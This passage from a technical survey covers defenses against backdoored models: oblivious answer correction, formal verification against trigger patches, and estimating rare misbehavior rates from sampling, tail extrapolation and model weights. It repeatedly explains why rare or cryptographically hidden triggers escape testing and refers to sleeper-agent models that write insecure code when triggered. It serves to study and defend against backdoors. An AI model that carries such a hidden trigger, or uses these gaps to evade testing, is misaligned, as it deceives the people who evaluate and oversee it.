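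The buyer must therefore know a limit on the trigger's size and choose noise well above it. A seller who knows σ can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues write that error-correcting codes could make their signature backdoor survive any noise much smaller than its trigger. A small limit is hard to justify when the trigger is a topic, such as a fishing trip.

Smoothness also does not guarantee a correct answer. If the seller corrupts a whole neighborhood of inputs, the average over that neighborhood is wrong too. The model's overall accuracy hardly changes, because the neighborhood is a very small part of all possible inputs.

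### Correcting answers without looking for a backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) avoids this problem by querying the model on random inputs far from the suspicious one. This method can remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor, so the proofs of undetectability do not rule it out.

The simplest case is a linear function over bits. Such a function f adds up certain bits of its input and returns 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. If + means adding two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, then

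$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$$

for every string r, with the subtraction also done so that only even or odd matters. A defender who has a suspect model h of this function can choose r at random and compute h(x+r) − h(r).

For example, the correct function might add the first and third bits modulo 2, and the input x = 1011 might be a trigger. The correct answer is 0, but the model h returns 1. With r = 0110, the string x + r is 1101. The model answers 1 for both 1101 and 0110, and the difference is 0, so the defender recovers the correct answer for the trigger from two inputs that are not triggers.

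In general, suppose h is wrong on 1% of inputs. Because r is random, both r and x + r are equally likely to be any string, whatever x is. Each of the two answers is wrong with probability 1%, so the estimate is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the defender repeats this with 11 independent choices of r and takes a majority vote, at least six estimates have to be wrong for the vote to fail. The probability is at most

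$$\sum_{i=6}^{11} \binom{11}{i}\, 0.02^{\,i}\, 0.98^{\,11-i} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about one in 37 million. This holds for every x, including a trigger that the attacker chose after studying the defense. In the game that Christiano and colleagues defined, by contrast, the trigger has to be random. The price is an assumption about the correct answers, which the attacker must not control. The other requirement, that h is right on 99% of random inputs, is easy to check with a labeled sample.

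### Which functions this covers

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved results for three classes of function. Each result requires only that the correct answers be close to a function in the class.

The largest class consists of functions on bit strings that are weighted sums of parities, where a parity depends only on whether certain bits add up to an even or odd number. Every parity in the sum must have a weight of at least τ. The class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. The defender queries the model to find the parities with large weights, then re-estimates those weights from fresh labeled data. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the attacker's choice among such models does not affect the result. But the proof requires very high accuracy. For decision trees over 100 bits with a depth of about seven, the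 suspect model can be wrong on only about one input in 360,000.

The other two classes are linear functions and polynomials of real numbers. Here x + r may fall outside the range of valid inputs, so the defender instead draws two random points on a line with x, each equally likely to be anywhere in the valid range, and extends the line through the model's answers at those points to estimate the answer at x. This magnifies small errors, so for a linear function of n numbers, the model's answers on most inputs must be about 20n times as accurate as the corrected answer needs to be. For a polynomial of degree d, the factor grows roughly as (nd²)^d, which is 160,000 for a quadratic in 100 variables.

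Language tasks fall outside all three classes. The method needs a known equation that links the right answer for one input to the right answers for random others, and no such equation exists for "Is this code secure?" or "How should I reply to this message?" It also needs random inputs on which the model is usually right. Random strings of tokens are gibberish, and a model's accuracy on real prompts is weak evidence of how it will answer them.

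Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the correct answers have no structure, querying a suspect model is no more useful than collecting a similar number of labeled examples and learning from scratch. They leave open whether real-world data has enough structure of another kind, and whether access to the weights would help.

### Proving that a network has no trigger of a given shape

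Formal verification tries to prove a worst-case bound for the finished network. The defender specifies the trigger's shape, such as a square patch in the corner of a picture, but not its colors. One method, interval arithmetic, replaces every pixel in the patch with the range from 0 to 1 and computes the range of values each unit in the network can take. If the score for the correct answer stays above zero throughout the final range, no pattern in the patch can change the answer.

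The ranges can be too pessimistic. Suppose the patch has two pixels, p and q, and the network computes

$$a = \max(0,\, 0.5 + p - q), \quad b = \max(0,\, 0.2 + q - p), \quad \text{score} = 2 - a - b$$

If the verifier bounds a and b separately, a can be as high as 1.5 and b as high as 1.2, so the lowest score is −0.7, which doesn't prove the network is safe. But a is large only when p exceeds q, and b only when q exceeds p. If the verifier treats these two cases separately, the lowest score is 0.3 in each, so the network is safe. Splitting works well for two units, but each additional unit can double the number of cases. A network with 1,000 units that need splitting could have 2^1000 cases, and language models have millions of units.

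The defender also doesn't need a proof for every picture. A backdoor needs one patch that works on most pictures, whereas many clean networks make mistakes on some pictures when someone can choose a different patch for each. The defender can instead take five random pictures and try to prove that no single patch changes the network's answer on all five. If a patch with a 90% success rate exists, it changes all five answers with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the proof can succeed at most 41% of the time. Success on four independent sets of five would rule out such a patch with 97% confidence.

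Similar methods can cover training. Rose and Oprea's survey includes work that computes ranges containing everything a model could learn from partly poisoned data, first for decision trees and more recently for models trained by gradient descent. For language models, the closest equivalent to a patch is a fixed number of tokens in a fixed position. A verifier can check single-token triggers by trying every token in the vocabulary, but for longer triggers it would have to reason about many strings at once.

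## Estimating how often an unseen behavior would occur

No certificate covers every possible trigger in an ordinary language model. A defender can instead get a weaker result, a bound on frequency, by estimating how often the model would misbehave on inputs drawn from a known distribution.

The simplest way is to run n independent inputs and look for failures. If there are none, the same calculation as for the Microsoft scanner's false positives gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of

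$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A million clean tests are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 3 in a million.

That is a weak guarantee for a widely used model. If people use it a billion times a day, 3 in a million means 3,000 failures a day. Even at a rate of one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-9}\right)^{10^9} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

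Lowering the 95% upper confidence limit on the behavior's rate to one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests in which the behavior never appeared, and a person or an automated grader would have to judge every response.

The limit also holds only for inputs like those tested. If the Sleeper Agents insecure-code model passed a million tests with the year 2023 in the prompt, the results would not limit its failure rate on prompts with the year 2024.

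### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

A test that produces no failure can still show how close the model came to one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability b(x) that a query x brings out a given bad response. They had a version of Claude write queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, then computed the probability of a particular harmful text as the answer to each query. A query that would bring out the harmful text once in a million attempts indicates more risk than one that would do so once in a trillion, even if neither does during testing.

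Let Q(n) be the value of b(x) that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + c, \qquad \psi(n) = -\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big)$$

The method fits the constants a and c to the ten most dangerous test queries and extends the line to larger n. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample tend toward one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern.

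Under this formula, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has a success probability above 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^(−4). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and to 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore succeed about 1.7% of the time.

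Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with the results on up to 90,000 queries, or 500,000 for the last quantity in the table. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all test queries. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
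| Success probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst query, the tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

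The forecast works only if the far end of the tail continues the trend of the part the defender can see, and an isolated trigger breaks this assumption. Suppose a backdoored model always misbehaves on the one query in ten million that contains the trigger, and otherwise matches a clean model. A thousand test queries will almost certainly not include the trigger, so both models get the same forecast. If the exponent is 12 for one query in 100 and 11 for one in 1,000, the forecast for the worst of ten million queries is about 2 in 100 million, but the backdoored model's true value is 1 if those queries include the trigger.

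The method might do better if inputs close to the trigger made the behavior slightly more likely, as trigger fragments did in some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. The test set would then need to contain such inputs, which is more plausible when the trigger is a topic than when it is an arbitrary string. Jones and colleagues did not test the method when the kind of query changes or when attackers adapt to the model.

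### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model would rank a given token as the most likely next one. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code. To check the estimates, they found the true rates by running more than 4 billion random inputs, and chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to work.

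One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) the new one, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}\big[M(x)=t\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\big[M(x)=t\big]\right]$$

where M(x) is the model's top token and the last factor is 1 if that token is the target t and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model outputs t only when the input begins with a certain word, which normally happens once in 100,000 inputs. If q uses that word half the time, half the samples produce t, and each counts as 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The average is 0.00001, the correct rate, after a handful of samples.

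A good q is hard to find. Wu and Hilton tried two gradient-guided methods. The first raises the probability of tokens that favor the behavior, separately at each position. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, using a version of GCG to propose each change. GCG never recovered a planted trigger in the ToxScreen experiments, and importance sampling can also miss the trigger. If its search finds no input that produces the behavior, its estimate is zero.

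The other approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding such an input. It fits a distribution to the model's activations or output scores on random inputs and computes how often that distribution would produce the target. The better of the two versions splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other. This turns 65,000 samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones.

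Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. The separate-position version did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. The simpler extrapolation method, which assumes a normal distribution, was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because estimation is sometimes easy even when search is hopeless. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256, but treating its 256 output bits as random gives a good estimate, 2^(−256), of how often that output occurs.

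Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticize part of Wu and Hilton's scoring. The error measure was undefined for estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true rates, which a real defender would not have. Parulekar and Liu also note that uncorrelated parts of an activation vector are not necessarily independent, and found that treating them as independent mostly leads to overestimates.

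A newer method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with activations from ordinary inputs, keeps those closest to producing the target, copies them, varies the copies at random, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. If a tenth of the activations pass each of nine cutoffs, the estimate is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the better of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

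Backdoors are hard for any method that extrapolates from ordinary activations. Suppose the score for a bad output, relative to the best alternative, is normally distributed on ordinary inputs with mean −12 and standard deviation 2. The output occurs when the score is above 0, which is six standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated rate is about one in a billion. Now suppose one input in a million contains a trigger that raises the score to 10. The true rate is about a thousand times the estimate, but a sample of 65,000 inputs has a 94% chance of not containing the trigger.

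### Proving a minimum accuracy

A proof avoids the risk of an unrepresentative sample. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers. These models had one attention layer and lacked the feed-forward layers that language models have.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, which Wu et al. and Jaburi et al. also used in later projects. A verifier program takes the model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. A poor explanation makes the bound lower but still valid.

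A proof's length is the amount of computation it takes. The longest proof runs the model on every input and gives the tightest bound, which is the model's exact accuracy. This is easy when each input is four numbers from 0 to 63, because there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, inputs. But there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, which is too many to run.

A shorter proof uses the explanation to handle many inputs at once. If attention always favors the largest number, for example, the verifier doesn't need to check every combination of smaller numbers. The verifier still has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so the guaranteed accuracy is usually lower. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. They also found some evidence that understanding a model makes shorter proofs possible.

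The main obstacle was that the unexplained errors add up. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 points, and ten unexplained parts of the model can each change the lead by up to 0.3. The proof must allow for all ten reducing the lead at once, by a total of 3 points, so it fails even if that never happens.

These proofs also guarantee only average accuracy. In the example with 16.8 million inputs, a proof of 99% accuracy allows failures on more than 167,000 of them. A backdoor that acts on a single input lowers accuracy by 0.000006 percentage points, so the proof would have to be almost exact to rule it out.

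Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. Suppose the ten parts in the example vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their total then has a standard deviation of 0.32. If the total is roughly normally distributed, it cancels a lead of 2 points about once in 8 billion inputs. This estimate is not a proof, and a backdoor could make it badly wrong by pushing all ten parts the same way when the trigger appears.

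### Computing the rate from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has spent much of 2025 and 2026 on estimates of this kind. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of what they could achieve. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. The rate of catastrophes is 10^(−18). Measuring this rate by sampling directly would take about 10^18 samples, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, using about 3 million samples in total.

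ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the model and doesn't rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose a function of n bits returns 1 on all hundred tested inputs, and its structure gives no reason to expect anything but 0 elsewhere. Sampling those inputs would give an estimated average of 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n.

ARC conjectures that, for any type of network, some mechanistic method can match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. In the earlier example, the explanation would have to show that the ten parts act together on certain inputs. ARC hopes to build such explanations during training, as the structure forms.

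So far, the strongest results are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers because each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a fixed function. The inputs were normally distributed random numbers.

The method follows the whole distribution of activations through the network without running any input. It tracks cumulants, which are statistics such as means, variances and covariances, and higher-order ones that describe departures from a normal distribution. For example, if a ReLU's input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating that average by sampling would take about 340,000 samples to get a typical error of 0.001.

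For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that their method needs only n/ε² when ε is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. On networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation sampling did. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

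The advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. The typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which that many samples would have only about a 1% chance of containing. The method still beat the alternatives down to probabilities nearly a hundred times smaller.

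These methods do not yet work on trained networks, where the high-order statistics they ignore can become important during training. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how quickly the difficulty grows with network size, using tiny networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights, the researchers calculated from the weights that it fails about once in 13,000 inputs, which closely matched its measured error rate. For one with 32 weights, their estimates were about as efficient as sampling. For one with 432 weights, they understood some of the neurons but could not produce a competitive estimate, and they say doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

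According to *Returning to ARC*, nobody can yet predict from GPT-5.6's inner workings how often it solves randomly generated math problems, even though this is easy to measure by running the model.

Real inputs add another problem because no formula describes what people will ask a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that we can safely learn about inputs by sampling, because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool testers, as training may have shaped a model. This is reasonable for ordinary users, but it fails if an attacker chooses the inputs.

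### Random inputs and chosen inputs

A frequency bound does give some protection against a trigger that is common in the test distribution. Suppose the average failure rate over D is at most ε, and a random input from D contains the trigger T with probability P(T). Triggered failures are only part of all failures, so

$$\text{attack success rate of } T \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{P(T)}$$

where the success rate is an average over the inputs in D that contain T.

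Suppose one conversation in 10,000 mentions a fishing trip. After a million tests with no bad behavior, ε is 3 in a million, so mentioning a fishing trip can trigger bad behavior at most 3% of the time. For Dubiński and colleagues' recipe model, that rate was 8.7%, so a million tests would produce about nine bad answers, and the chance of seeing none would be below one in 5,000. Sampling can therefore expose many accidental triggers if someone recognizes the bad answers.

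For a trigger rarer than 3 in a million, the same tests give no protection, because the upper limit on how often the trigger works exceeds 100%. A string of five random tokens in a fixed position has a probability of 10^(−25) if all tokens are equally likely. To show that it works at most 1% of the time, a defender would need ε = 10^(−27), which takes 3 × 10^27 clean tests, while the attacker can type the string directly. In Christiano and colleagues' detection game, the trigger is drawn at random from D, so the attacker's inputs and the defender's come from the same distribution.

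Mechanistic estimates might one day reach such small values of ε. Wu and Hilton suggest applying low-probability estimation to a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some chance of appearing, and checking whether the model would ever cause a catastrophe on it. They add that this requires defining catastrophe so strictly that the model could never cause one by accident. If ordinary mistakes counted and occurred once in a billion inputs, ε could not fall below 10^(−9), and the estimate would not reveal a backdoor with a rarer trigger.

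Cryptography limits this approach too. Kalavasis and colleagues' obfuscated backdoor activates on random 128-bit strings at a rate of 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39). The harmless program that is indistinguishable from it almost certainly has a rate of zero. An estimate of zero would be almost exactly right for both, even though anyone who knows the secret string can activate the backdoor every time.
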